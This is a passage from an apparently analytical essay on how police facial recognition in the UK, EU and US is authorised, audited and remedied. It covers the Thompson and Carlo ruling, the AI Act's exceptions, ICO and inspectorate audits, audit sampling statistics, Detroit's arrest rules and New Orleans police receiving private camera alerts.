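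It may be right to decide one man's claim by considering only the intrusion on him. But a government deciding whether to scan millions of people needs to add up the intrusion on all of them, because even a slight intrusion on each could together outweigh a small number of arrests. Human rights law gives that total little weight when one person sues, which is a reason for an elected body to consider it.

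### Thompson and Carlo

Shaun Thompson volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that works with young people in areas of London affected by violence. Police questioned him after the cameras mistook him for his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail and suspected of causing grievous bodily harm to Thompson himself. Holgate and Farbey record that officers doubted the match but still made him prove his identity, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints.

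Thompson sued in May 2024 with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group. The force adopted a new policy that September and later paid him a settlement. Big Brother Watch credits the lawsuit with bringing about the policy review. The judgment notes, however, that the force had decided on the review in March, before the claim but about three weeks after the stop. The claimants then challenged the new policy, which permits live facial recognition in only three kinds of case:

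- **Hotspots**, which are small areas with high or rapidly rising crime, or where missing people are likely to be.
- **Protective security operations**, which guard critical infrastructure or public events where intelligence suggests a threat. The force used the cameras in this way at the Notting Hill Carnival and Heathrow Airport in 2025.
- **Specific intelligence** that a person who qualifies for a watchlist is likely to be at a particular place.

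The policy limits the watchlist in each case. At a crime hotspot, for example, the list may include people suspected of the types of offence common there, anyone suspected of a serious crime, and anyone wanted by the courts. An authorising officer must also decide that the deployment is proportionate, which includes asking whether a less intrusive method would work.

The High Court dismissed the claim in April 2026, finding that the policy did not let officers act on "whim, caprice, malice or predilection", a phrase from an earlier case. The claimants had objected that the force could identify a hotspot from "operational experience". The judges took this to mean the specialist knowledge of the whole force, applied to a specific question about crime rates, and contrasted it with the individual hunches that had troubled the European Court of Human Rights in a stop and search case. They found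 that the rules about why, whom and where to search reinforced one another, and that proportionality further limited all three.

These are real limits, but the hotspot rule may restrict less than it seems to. The force divides London into hexagons 400 metres from corner to corner. A hexagon counts as a hotspot if its crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising there, is in the top quarter for the local command area. A quarter of hexagons will therefore always qualify on crime rate alone, even if crime falls everywhere. The police may also put cameras on access routes within about 300 metres of a hotspot. By my calculation, a hexagon with a 300-metre margin covers about seven times the area of the hexagon alone, so evenly scattered hotspots would put almost the whole city within range. Real hotspots cluster, so the true area is smaller.

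Thompson and Carlo submitted a mathematician's reports on how much of London the policy covered, but the judges refused to admit them because they did not help resolve a point of law. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) adds that many busy places are not hotspots and that some quiet ones are. A legislature would want to know how much of the city the cameras could cover, though a court concerned with arbitrariness could reasonably decide the case without that information.

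Each name added to a hotspot watchlist slightly increases a passer-by's chance of being stopped by mistake, because false alerts rise with the length of the list, as figures in the judgment show. At the current threshold, that chance is very small. The judges thought that including people who need not have any connection with the area, such as those wanted by the courts, made no difference to innocent people's rights, since the cameras would be scanning for someone in any case. This part of their reasoning is harder to accept, because it is true of the scanning but not of the mistaken stops. The objection would probably not have changed the result, because a rule can be clear and still cause too many false alerts.

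The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that the force had breached its statutory duty to consider equality, and the judges found their submissions about race too thin to affect the result. William Page, a law lecturer writing on the legal blog Inforrm, points out that the court therefore never decided whether the force's use of the cameras was necessary. The judges accepted that the force might have used the same watchlist in two different places, but said the way the claim had been prepared did not allow them to reach a conclusion about this.

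They also declined to consider permanent cameras, like those in Croydon, because doing so would involve speculation. By June 2026, the force had announced that it would install fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year and extend them across London from 2027, according to Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026). Officers will be able to move the cameras between lampposts and will switch them on only for deployments. The force announced this expansion without a ruling on fixed cameras or a statute governing them.

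Thompson announced after the judgment that he would seek to appeal. Even if he wins, the court will not choose a policy for London. Holgate and Farbey say that courts are not responsible for the political and social choices involved in policing. Under this model, the police make those choices and can replace the policy whenever they like, provided the new one is also clear enough.

### A law for England and Wales

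The government does not think current police use is unlawful, but the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* argues for legislation on the grounds that using the technology "at significantly greater scale" requires more specific rules. Parliament would therefore be approving an expansion of police use as well as limiting it.

The government promised the law in May 2026, as part of a Police Reform Bill, and announced its plan on 4 November. The Home Office promises an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). IBTimes UK reports in *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026) that deployments would have to be proportionate and based on intelligence, and that officers would need grounds to believe that wanted people may be in the area.

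The last condition resembles one that Bridges asked for and the courts considered unnecessary, so Parliament can require more than human rights law does. How much this condition would restrict police depends on its wording. With a watchlist as long as London's, police would have grounds to believe that someone on it may be in almost any busy street. The condition would restrict them much more if they needed grounds to expect particular people there.

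The plan also requires independent tests of whether the software discriminates by age, gender or race, as Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports. These tests cover part of Green's first stage, but he would also want evidence about the officers who act on the software's alerts.

The consultation, one of two exercises that informed the plan, ran from December 2025 to February 2026 and received 13,845 submissions. Many respondents wanted police to use the technology only exceptionally, and only where less intrusive methods would not work, according to Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*. People choose whether to answer a consultation, so these responses cannot show what the public as a whole thinks.

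In a separate public dialogue, participants asked for regular audits, special training in handling misidentifications, and penalties for deliberate misuse. They wanted members of the public and academics on the oversight body, alongside the Home Office or the police. They feared racial profiling but also thought the police were too slow to respond to crime. Both exercises produced material that Parliament could use in making a decision, but neither gave the public the power to decide.

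Campaign groups want stricter rules. Eleven of them, including Big Brother Watch, Justice, the Open Rights Group and Liberty, responded to the May announcement with a list of "minimum, necessary protections". Liberty's consultation response asked for a short list of permitted purposes in legislation and for independent authorisation, on the model of the AI Act. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* asks for an oversight body that could refuse any request for live facial recognition. These proposals would take the decision about each use away from the police, which criteria alone would not do.

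Government documents published with the plan already discuss live facial recognition for "general immigration enforcement", which could include civil breaches as well as crimes. At the port of Holyhead, trials in November 2025 and February 2026 recorded 10,264 faces and two alerts. Someone might accept cameras used to find violent offenders but object to using the same cameras to find people who have overstayed a visa. If the statute lists the permitted purposes, Parliament has to vote on whether to allow both uses, but if it leaves the purposes to guidance, ministers may be able to decide themselves. The government has said that the seriousness of a crime should be one factor among several.

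Parliament must also consider whose pictures the police may search. Merseyside Police have held back from using facial recognition partly because about 300,000 of their custody photographs are overdue for deletion. A law that regulated only the cameras would leave the people in those photographs exposed to false matches.

Scotland legislated before its police used live facial recognition. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Commissioner welcomes plan for strengthened legal framework around Live Facial Recognition* says that a 2020 Act and a code of practice approved by the Scottish Parliament in 2022 already cover police images, although no Scottish force has yet deployed the technology. If one does, the existing rules will apply from the first day. In England, Parliament will decide after police have already bought the cameras and come to rely on them, so it may find them harder to refuse.

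### The AI Act's two permissions

The EU's AI Act forbids police to use real-time remote biometric identification in public places unless this is strictly necessary for one of three purposes. The first is to search for missing people or for specific victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking. The second is to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life. The third is to look for suspects in a listed set of serious crimes, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

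Under Article 5, these exceptions apply only in countries whose national law permits the use and sets detailed rules for it. A parliament may allow all, some or none of the three purposes, and if it passes no such law, the ban remains complete in that country. Police must also obtain permission for each use from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision binds them. The court or authority must find the use necessary and proportionate, and limit how long it lasts, where it takes place and whom it targets.

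London's practice differs from the AI Act at almost every point. The Metropolitan Police's policy covers theft and immigration offences, the force's own officers authorise deployments, and its watchlist holds thousands of people. The AI Act lets police use live identification only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person. A watchlist of 17,000 people would be very hard to reconcile with that limit.

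Parliament decides which purposes justify scanning the public, and its members can lose their seats over that decision. A judge has no democratic mandate, but can examine a particular request and refuse it if it relies on too broad a reading of the law. A judge who hears only from the police may still approve nearly every request, for much the same reason that a reviewer who sees only the software's answer tends to agree with it. Appointing someone to argue against each request would help.

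The rules for recorded images are looser. Article 26(10) requires police to seek authorisation within 48 hours when they search for a suspect or convicted person, but not when they use the software to initially identify a potential suspect based on verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. This exception could cover many police searches of CCTV images.

### City councils

City departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, have needed the council's permission for surveillance technology since 2018. A department must publish a report on how it would use the technology, the likely effects and who would control it. The council discusses the report at a public meeting and then votes. Green takes this ordinance as his model for local government. The process suits identification systems well because residents can attend the meeting, and the councillors who vote probably use the same streets as they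 do.

Some American councils have used their power to refuse facial recognition by banning it for city departments, as San Francisco did in 2019 and Cambridge in 2020. According to Green, such bans took concerted local campaigns against considerable resistance from public agencies. This suggests that councils can refuse when residents organise, but it is weaker evidence of how they would treat an ordinary request that attracts no campaign.

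Comparing the first drafts of proposals with the versions councils approved, and counting the proposals that departments withdrew, would be more informative than counting refusals. A council that approved every request might not be scrutinising them, or police might have learned to submit only proposals that it would accept. A council that regularly cut watchlists or added reporting duties would be exercising real control even if it never refused a request.

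A city's vote binds the city's own departments but not federal agents, so an immigration officer could still use Mobile Fortify on a resident whose council has banned facial recognition.

### When the majority is the danger

In March 2025, Hungary's parliament passed a law aimed at Pride marches. It banned public assemblies that broke the country's restrictions on showing homosexuality to children, and let the authorities fine people who attended a banned march up to 200,000 forints (about €500). In the same law, the elected parliament approved both the police's use of facial recognition and its purpose, which was to identify those people.

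One objection is that Parliament passed the bill the day after its introduction, which left no time for public scrutiny, though a year of hearings might have produced the same vote. The more serious problem lies in the third step of the argument, that people exposed to a risk should have a say. Most of the Hungarians whose representatives passed the law had no plans to attend a Pride march, and they could outvote the minority who did. A vote is a fairer way to approve a risk when the voters share it. A group that bears most of a risk needs protection that a majority cannot remove.

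In *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of Nikolay Glukhin, who travelled on the Moscow metro in August 2019 with a life-size cardboard figure of a protester who was facing prison. Police found pictures of him online, identified him and arrested him in the metro a week later. A Russian court fined him for failing to give notice of a solo demonstration. The European Court inferred that the police had used facial recognition, partly because Russian law did not require them to keep any record that could have proved it.

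The judges doubted that Russian law was clear enough, but they ruled on the ground that using such intrusive technology against a peaceful protester was not "necessary in a democratic society", and found violations of his rights to private life and free expression. On that reasoning, even a clear statute would not have justified the prosecution. Thompson and Carlo did not put the question of necessity to the High Court, so its approval of London's policy does not show that every use of the policy would survive a legal challenge.

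Hungary's law would face the same objection in Strasbourg. It is also hard to reconcile with the AI Act, since attending a banned march is far less serious than the crimes for which police may use live identification. But the ban on live use might not apply if police photographed the marchers and searched the pictures the next day. The Act's authorisation rule for recorded images has not yet taken effect. Courts can also be slow or powerless. The judgment in Glukhin's case came almost four years after his arrest, by which time Russia had left the Convention.

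On this argument, elected representatives must approve identification systems, but their approval cannot make every use of them legitimate. Their approval works best when judges can still strike down what the majority has approved, and when the law requires records that would let a protester prove how the police found him.

### Secrecy, expertise and delay

Parliament could publish the categories of people who may go on a watchlist without publishing their names. Police may object that a public debate would teach criminals how to avoid the cameras. The European Court of Human Rights considered a similar concern about telephone tapping in *Malone v United Kingdom* (1984). It held that the law must make clear to the public in what circumstances police may listen to calls, but need not let a suspect predict when they will listen to his. The Metropolitan Police already publishes its policy on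 using the cameras, which lets the force withhold notice of a deployment in urgent cases or to protect intelligence.

The objection has more force against covert facial recognition, which the published policy does not cover. The public can debate whether to allow it but cannot easily assess its results, so a judge who can see the secret material has to do some of the checking for them. Suppliers' trade secrets are a weaker reason for secrecy. Green wants the source code open to scrutiny, but councillors would learn more from the error rates at the threshold and watchlist size that the police intend to use.

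Few councillors could interpret a table of those error rates unaided, but they do not have to run the tests, just as they do not have to design the bridges they pay for. A laboratory can tell them how many more wanted people a lower threshold would find and how many more innocent people it would flag, but not how many mistaken stops one arrest is worth. The police's chief scientific adviser was partly making that last judgement when he doubted that Essex should lower its threshold. His judgement may well have been good, but his scientific training gave him no special authority to make it.

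Legislators could set the highest false-alert rate they would accept, overall and for any one group, and leave the technical staff to find a threshold that meets it. They should not fix a threshold such as 0.64 in a statute, because scores differ between products and the number would be out of date once a different product was bought.

Even in an emergency such as a child abduction, where the objection about delay is strongest, police would not have to wait for a council meeting, because approval of the system comes long before the emergency. Only the particular use is urgent. The AI Act lets police begin live identification in a justified emergency without prior authorisation if they request authorisation within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. Gikay (2026) proposes matching the level of authorisation to the risk when police search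 other bodies' databases. Under the same principle, a search for one missing person could get a quicker decision than a month of scanning in a shopping street.

Over longer periods, the effect of delay depends on what police may do in the meantime. The Metropolitan Police started using live facial recognition in 2016 and made it fully operational in January 2020, but the government did not announce its plan for a law until November 2026. Big Brother Watch (2026) called on the force to stop installing fixed cameras "until, at least, Parliament has spoken". Under the AI Act's default, the police would have had to wait for Parliament's decision, which would have given them a strong reason to press for one. Because police in England could continue without a decision, the delay disadvantaged the people who wanted limits.

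## Enforcing the requirements in public bodies

A legislature can forbid police to arrest anyone on a face match alone, but a detective may still make the arrest because she does not know the rule or thinks nobody will check. Enforcing such a rule in a public body requires five things: a duty, a record of what the body did, someone independent who checks the record against the duty, a power to stop the system, and a remedy for the people it has harmed. Each depends on the earlier ones. For instance, an auditor cannot examine a search that nobody logged, and a regulator cannot suspend software for a fault it does not know about.

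Scotland has the statute and code of practice that England lacks, but its record-keeping is weak. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 4,006 searches in the year to March 2024, of which 81, or 2%, produced a possible match or lead. Police Scotland could not say how many of these led to an arrest or how many were wrong, and it did not audit the searches, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish police hold almost no data on facial recognition use*. The low rate might mean that the people sought were rarely in the database, or it might reflect a software fault that had made many custody photographs too small to search.

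People in English custody photographs have a court ruling in their favour but no remedy, and police can still search their faces. In 2012, the High Court gave the Metropolitan Police a "reasonable" period to revise its policy on keeping the photographs, and warned that this meant months rather than years. Sampson, in *Why biometrics are an urgent agenda item for police oversight boards*, puts the delay since then at 170 months. Sampson, a former biometrics commissioner who is now a director of the facial recognition company Facewatch, says the Metropolitan Police have made significant progress. But recent audits found another force still keeping pictures of people who had not been charged or convicted. According to an explanation reported by Computer Weekly, part of the obstacle is that the database cannot delete images in bulk.

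### Assessing a system before use

Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. The assessment must cover how the body will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups it is likely to affect, and how it could harm them. It must also describe the human oversight and what the body will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The body then sends the results to the national regulator for the Act, which for police biometrics is normally the data protection authority.

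The regulator does not have to approve the assessment that Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires, so a police force could describe a serious risk, send in the form and go ahead. The rule is stricter for live identification, which a court or authority can permit under Article 5 only if the force has completed the assessment. The public will see only a summary of the results, which most public bodies have to enter in a public EU database. Police, migration and border authorities register in a closed section and can leave the summary out. The EU has also postponed Article 27 to December 2027.

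British police already have to assess the data protection risks of a system like this. Essex Police published its assessment in 2025, reporting one false alert in more than 383,000 comparisons and promising a threshold of "0.6 or above" so that the software would treat groups equally. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that Big Brother Watch traced this threshold to the laboratory's tests of NEC software. Essex uses Corsight software, whose scores use a different scale. Anyone who compared the assessment with the product could have found the mistake, but a campaign group found it, and could do so only because the force had published the assessment.

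A force can catch such mistakes earlier through purchase conditions, which a supplier has little reason to accept once it has the contract. Before it pays, the force can require error rates for the product it is buying, at the threshold and watchlist size it intends to use. It can also require the supplier to provide usable logs, a way to delete records in bulk, and any information a court may later order the force to disclose.

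A force should also test the system on its own streets. University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past Essex's cameras and found that the system detected 50.7% of those on the watchlist, compared with 89% in the National Physical Laboratory's test at the same threshold. The laboratory had replayed video from other forces' cameras, so both figures may be accurate for the conditions tested. A force that had bought the system because of the 89% figure would still want to know why it detected so many fewer people on its own cameras.

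### What the logs leave out

The AI Act requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months. That may be long enough for a regulator that inspects often, but a defendant may need the logs for longer. Francisco Arteaga waited three and a half years for a court to order disclosure of the search that led police to him. Article 26(10) helps by requiring police to document each search of recorded images in the case file and to report every year on their use of such systems. These duties also start in December 2027.

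In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed a requirement to log the justification each time someone consults personal data in an automated police system. The government reasoned that an officer who looks up a record improperly is unlikely to enter the real reason. That is true of an officer spying on a former partner, but one who believes that a match proves identity would probably say so in the log, and a supervisor who read the entry could correct the mistake before an arrest.

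Big Brother Watch warns that where police do not log their searches, someone could become a suspect with no documented reason. The person's lawyer would then have no record of the search to request, and an auditor sampling search records would not find it.

### The Information Commissioner's audits

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, can order a police force to change or stop its use of personal data. For facial recognition, it started with audits that the forces agreed to. The ICO's *Executive summary of the South Wales Police and Gwent Police audit report* notes that the two Welsh forces agreed to be audited. The other audits covered the Essex, Leicestershire, West Yorkshire and Greater Manchester police forces. The auditors read policies, interviewed staff, inspected records and watched demonstrations.

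The ICO's *Facial recognition in policing* reports that the five audits together produced 107 recommendations. The most urgent concerned senior oversight and training, records of where data comes from and who receives it, the sources and retention of images, and checks for accuracy and bias. Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* reports that the forces accepted 93 recommendations in full and 14 in part. Live systems generally did better than retrospective searches. Greater Manchester Police received only a "limited" rating for its retrospective searches because it had no policy for using the national database and had not defined who was responsible for what.

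An agreed audit gives auditors access without a legal dispute, and staff may speak more openly if they do not expect a penalty. But the acceptance rate measures what forces have promised to do. They have submitted action plans, but planned training for investigators does not protect anyone until it takes place.

Essex received "reasonable" assurance for live facial recognition, although it had already stopped using the system because of possible bias. The auditors were judging whether the force had proper procedures for handling data, and a force can have those while running software that treats people unequally. A resident who read only the rating would probably draw the wrong conclusion about bias. The ICO has since called, in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), for all forces to test routinely for bias, whether it comes from the software, its training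 data or the make-up of the watchlist.

A later audit of the Metropolitan Police found the same gap between the two kinds of search. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* counts 11 recommendations on the live cameras and 18 on retrospective searches, including all three marked urgent. The force's data protection officer, who is supposed to oversee how it handles personal data, appeared "detached" from the management of the searches. The register of information assets did not list the Police National Database separately, and the auditors could not confirm that investigators met the deadlines for deleting the pictures they had searched with. Journalists and campaigners can watch officers use the live cameras, which operate in public beside a marked van, but probably only an auditor would notice that a register is incomplete.

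Even a regulator with legal powers depends on hearing about problems. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) records that the regulator learned of the bias in the national database's software only the week before the findings became public. Police chiefs had known for about a year. The ICO called not being told sooner "disappointing", since it had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

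### What the inspectorate found

HMICFRS, the inspectorate of police forces in England and Wales, visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency in March and April 2026 to examine their retrospective facial recognition searches, and published its report that November. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that experienced investigators generally understood that a match needs corroboration, but some others did not know that it is intelligence and not evidence. In a few cases, officers had relied too heavily on a match and taken inappropriate action as a result.

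Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that less experienced investigators were more likely to ask for a search. The people who most need supervision therefore use the technology most. In a Home Office survey, nearly two-thirds of police database users could not recall any facial recognition training in the previous year.

The inspectors could not establish whether the software's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. Forces make more than 300,000 searches a year but struggled to show that these helped them solve crimes. Both problems arise when forces do not record what happened after a match. If the technology works as well as the police believe, keeping better records would be in their own interest.

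HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* announces 16 recommendations. Every force should have a policy by mid-2027, and the government should set up independent oversight of all police facial recognition by the end of that year. But HMICFRS cannot compel forces to follow its advice. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* covers an earlier HMICFRS recommendation that forces make more searches, which the National Police Chiefs' Council, the body that coordinates the forces, welcomed. An inspectorate can reasonably want police to use a tool more and to use it properly, but greater use is easier to achieve, and forces increased their searches before they had improved their supervision.

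Responsibility for checking is also split among many bodies, so each can assume that another has looked at a problem. The Home Office's *Options assessment* lists seven kinds of oversight body with some role in this field and calls them a "patchwork".

### How much a 1% audit can find

Police forces are supposed to audit 1% of their retrospective searches. According to National Police Chiefs' Council figures, two forces had audited the required number of files and ten had audited more. Seven had no auditor, two had auditors who could not get into the database, and 22 sent an incomplete return or none. These groups total 43, the number of territorial forces in England and Wales, so it appears that 12 forces met the requirement and 31 either did not or could not show that they had.

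Full compliance would still leave a problem, because 1% of a small number is very small. If a share *r* of searches involved misuse and an auditor examines *n* of them at random, the chance that the sample contains no misuse at all is roughly

(1 − *r*)ⁿ

Two forces made more than 25,000 requests in the year to March 2026, while several made fewer than 1,000. If 2% of searches were misused, for example because investigators acted on the match without corroboration, an audit of 1% of searches might miss every case. The table shows how likely this would be.

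| Searches in the year | Files audited | Chance of missing all misuse | The same, if the auditor recognises half of it | Files needed for a 95% chance of drawing one misused search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 250 | 0.6% | 8% | about 150 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 36% | 60% | about 145 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 82% | 90% | about 140 |

The largest force would almost certainly discover the misuse. The smallest would probably report a clean audit, even though misuse was just as common there and had affected about 20 searches. Ten clean files are therefore very weak evidence that a force is using the system properly.

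The number of files an auditor needs hardly depends on the size of the force. Forces would find misuse much more reliably if each had to check about 150 searches a year, or all of them if it made fewer. The largest forces would have less checking to do than they do now, but a force with 1,000 searches would have to check about 15% of them. Small forces could reduce this work by having one auditor draw a combined sample, which would reveal misuse somewhere in the group but not which force had the worst record.

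One case of misuse does not show how common misuse is, and even a random sample gives only a rough estimate. If an auditor found five cases of misuse in a random sample of 250 searches, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.7% and 4.6%. Auditors can improve on a random sample by first checking searches that led to an arrest, where mistakes do the most harm. They should still draw some files at random, because the targeted group would miss a search that put an innocent person in a line-up but did not lead to an arrest.

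### Who can switch a system off

The police themselves have made the main decisions about when to restrict these systems. After the National Physical Laboratory found in 2024 that the national database's software returned more false matches for some groups, the police raised the threshold for a match. The National Police Chiefs' Council told chief constables of the change in November 2024, but lowered the threshold again later that month because forces complained about its effect on their work.

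The complaints may have been justified. Forces were suddenly finding fewer suspects, and because the laboratory used good photographs, its results may have understated how many suspects a higher threshold would miss with pictures from CCTV. But in the decision, nobody represented the people most likely to appear wrongly on a candidate list, and the ICO did not yet know about the bias. An outside body with power over the setting could have looked for a compromise, such as allowing the lower threshold for murders and kidnappings but keeping the higher one for shoplifting.

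Essex Police made a better decision when it paused its live cameras, but it also made that decision alone. A Cambridge study commissioned by the force prompted the pause. The study ran from January to June 2025, and the force last deployed the cameras before the pause on 26 August. The public learned of the pause in March 2026, when the ICO published its audit. By then the cameras had scanned 2.5 million people, according to Big Brother Watch.

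False alerts in the study were very rare, but four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, compared with about a quarter of the participants. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the researchers thought this "unlikely to be due to chance alone". If everyone had faced the same risk, at least four of the six would have been Black in about one in 27 such studies. Six people are too few to settle the question, but the result is hard to reconcile with the force's statement that neither of its studies found evidence of disproportionate false identification.

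A second study found no statistically significant bias, and the force revised its procedures and announced that it was ready to use the cameras again. The force deserves credit for commissioning a study that could embarrass it and acting on the result. But the officers who wanted to use the cameras also decided how long to pause, what evidence was good enough to restart, and when to tell the public. No rule governed pauses, so a chief constable under more pressure to make arrests could have decided each of these differently.

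The government's planned law would give an independent regulator the power to pause deployments and a role in a new code of practice, according to Biometric Update. The Home Office says the regulator will oversee police use of current and future technologies. How useful the power is will depend on details the law has yet to settle. The word "deployment" suits a van in a shopping street better than a database search, where the regulator would need the power to suspend searches or change a threshold. It would also need to receive test results as soon as the police do. If a force could restart on its own judgement, the regulator would have no control over when a pause ended.

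Under American federal rules, by contrast, the duty to stop is automatic. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, covers AI that it classes as "high-impact". Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, and offer people a way to appeal. They had a year to comply, and must stop using any system that does not meet these requirements. However, an agency's own chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must report its waivers to the budget office.

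The agency that wants to use the system therefore keeps the record, makes the first check and holds the power to stop. The Department of Homeland Security's inventory listed most of Mobile Fortify's safeguards as unfinished, but it predates the April 2026 deadline, so it does not show whether the department finished the work, waived it, or kept using the system without doing either. A person detained after a scan would struggle to rely on the memorandum in court, because it instructs agencies and does not create rights for individuals.

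### Fines against public bodies

The AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million for prohibited uses of AI and up to €15 million for breaches of many other duties, with higher limits for large companies. Article 99(8) lets each member state decide how far these fines apply to its public bodies. A police force that uses live facial recognition illegally could therefore be fined millions of euros in one country but not fined at all in another. The €15 million limit covers breaches of the general rules for deployers in Article 26 but not failure to carry out the impact assessment in Article 27, so any penalty for skipping the assessment depends on national law.

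There is a reasonable argument for exempting public bodies from fines. Fining a police force takes money from taxpayers and may leave fewer officers to answer emergency calls, while the chief who ignored the rule loses nothing personally. In 2024, the ICO fined the Police Service of Northern Ireland £750,000 for accidentally publishing details of its staff, and said it would have fined the force £5.6 million without its policy of sparing public budgets. More often, the ICO issues a reprimand. In August 2026, it gave the Metropolitan Police a reprimand and an enforcement notice, which is a binding order, over data protection failures.

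For an identification system, a binding order seems more useful than a fine. It acts directly on the source of the harm, and a police force that can't use its cameras until it has trained its staff has a strong reason to train them quickly. A fine makes more sense for a breach that has already ended, or for a force that ignores an order.

### Detroit's arrest rules

Courts usually become involved after the harm has occurred. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and young daughters, for stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched an image from the shop's security video to his old driving licence photograph. Detectives had then shown his photograph in a line-up to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on the video. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody for a crime he did not commit.

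He sued, and in June 2024 the city settled for $300,000 and a set of rules that a federal court can enforce for four years. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone on a face match alone, or on a match followed by a photo line-up. They may not put a matched person in a line-up unless independent and reliable evidence links that person to the crime. The city also agreed to train its officers on the technology's risks and to review cases since 2017 in which police had used it to obtain an arrest warrant.

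The line-up rule is the most important because it stops police from using a witness who picks out the software's candidate as the only corroboration for a match. A rule against arresting on a match "alone" would still let a detective rely on such a witness. Detroit police already treated matches as investigative leads when they arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023, after a carjacking victim had picked out her photograph.

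The settlement binds only Detroit. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who is not related to the Detroit plaintiff, on an accusation that he had exposed himself to a woman. The New York Times reported that facial recognition software had listed him as a possible match and that the woman had then picked him from a photo line-up. He was about eight inches taller than the man she had described, and his phone's location data placed him miles away. Under New York's policy, too, a match alone is not enough for an arrest. Detroit's rule would have required detectives to find other evidence against him before showing her his photograph, and comparing his height with her description would probably have ruled him out.

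### Damages and excluded evidence

Someone wrongly arrested can sue for damages, as Williams did and as Alvi Choudhury is doing in England. Biometric Update reports that Thames Valley Police acknowledged in writing that bias in the technology may have led to Choudhury's arrest. A successful claim compensates the person and may also uncover documents that an auditor never saw. But the person has to learn that a match was involved, find a lawyer and wait years for a result.

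American law adds two obstacles. An officer can escape liability if earlier cases had not clearly established that the conduct was unlawful, so it was significant that the Kentucky judge refused this immunity to the detective who arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio. A city is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation. A department with a good written policy can therefore blame the detective who ignored it, unless the claimant can use records of other people's cases to show that detectives regularly ignored it.

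Courts can also exclude evidence that police obtained unlawfully, which gives police a reason to follow the rules in cases they want to win. In the United States, this gives limited protection against a wrongful identification. In *United States v. Crews* (1980), police had illegally detained a robbery suspect and photographed him. The trial court excluded the victim's identifications from the photograph and a later line-up, but the Supreme Court let her identify him in the courtroom because she remembered him from the robbery. The New Jersey judges who ordered disclosure for Arteaga likewise refused to exclude the witnesses' identifications automatically. English judges have discretion to exclude prosecution evidence that would make a trial unfair.

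Excluding evidence mainly helps people against whom the police have found some. Someone like Williams has no stolen watch for a judge to exclude, and if prosecutors drop the case, there will be no trial.

| Measure | What it changes | Whom it reaches | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit recommendation | One force's policies, training and records | People whom the force searches for later | The force may not carry it out |
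| Order to stop | Use of the system | Everyone it would have scanned or matched | No compensation for past harm |
| Fine | The body's budget | Nobody directly | Taxpayers pay, and some countries may exempt public bodies |
| Damages | The claimant's losses | A wronged person who can find out and sue | Slow, and the practice may continue |
| Settlement with rules | How one department investigates | Suspects in one city | Ends after a few years and stops at the city limits |
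| Exclusion of evidence | What prosecutors may use | Defendants whose cases reach court | Little help to an innocent person whom police release |

### New Orleans

A 2022 New Orleans ordinance allowed police to use facial recognition only to look for specific suspects in violent crimes, and required the department to report its use to the city council. In May 2025, the Washington Post reported that officers had been receiving live alerts for about two years from Project NOLA, a private non-profit with more than 200 facial recognition cameras around the city. When a camera matched a passer-by to the non-profit's watchlist, an app sent the person's location to officers' phones. The newspaper linked the alerts to at least 34 arrests, and found that the department had left them out of its reports to the council. The police superintendent had suspended the alerts in April while she checked whether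 they complied with the ordinance.

Project NOLA gave the police a continuous search of the public, which the council had ruled out, and officers had installed an app to receive the results. The police could argue that they had not run a search, because a private body owned the cameras, ran the software and chose to pass on what it found, much as a shopkeeper might phone to report a wanted man. But a shopkeeper's call is an occasional tip about someone the caller has noticed, not a continuous search. If a department could avoid the ordinance by letting someone else own the cameras, the ordinance would restrict the police very little.

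None of the usual remedies fits well. A man whom the cameras correctly identified and police arrested on a valid warrant has no obvious claim for damages and would find it hard to have evidence excluded. In *Virginia v. Moore* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that evidence from an arrest made with probable cause was admissible under the Constitution even though state law had forbidden the arrest, and breaking a city ordinance is unlikely to change that result. Someone whom the system wrongly matched could sue, but would first have to learn about an alert that the department had not disclosed. The thousands of passersby whose faces the cameras scanned have no individual remedy.

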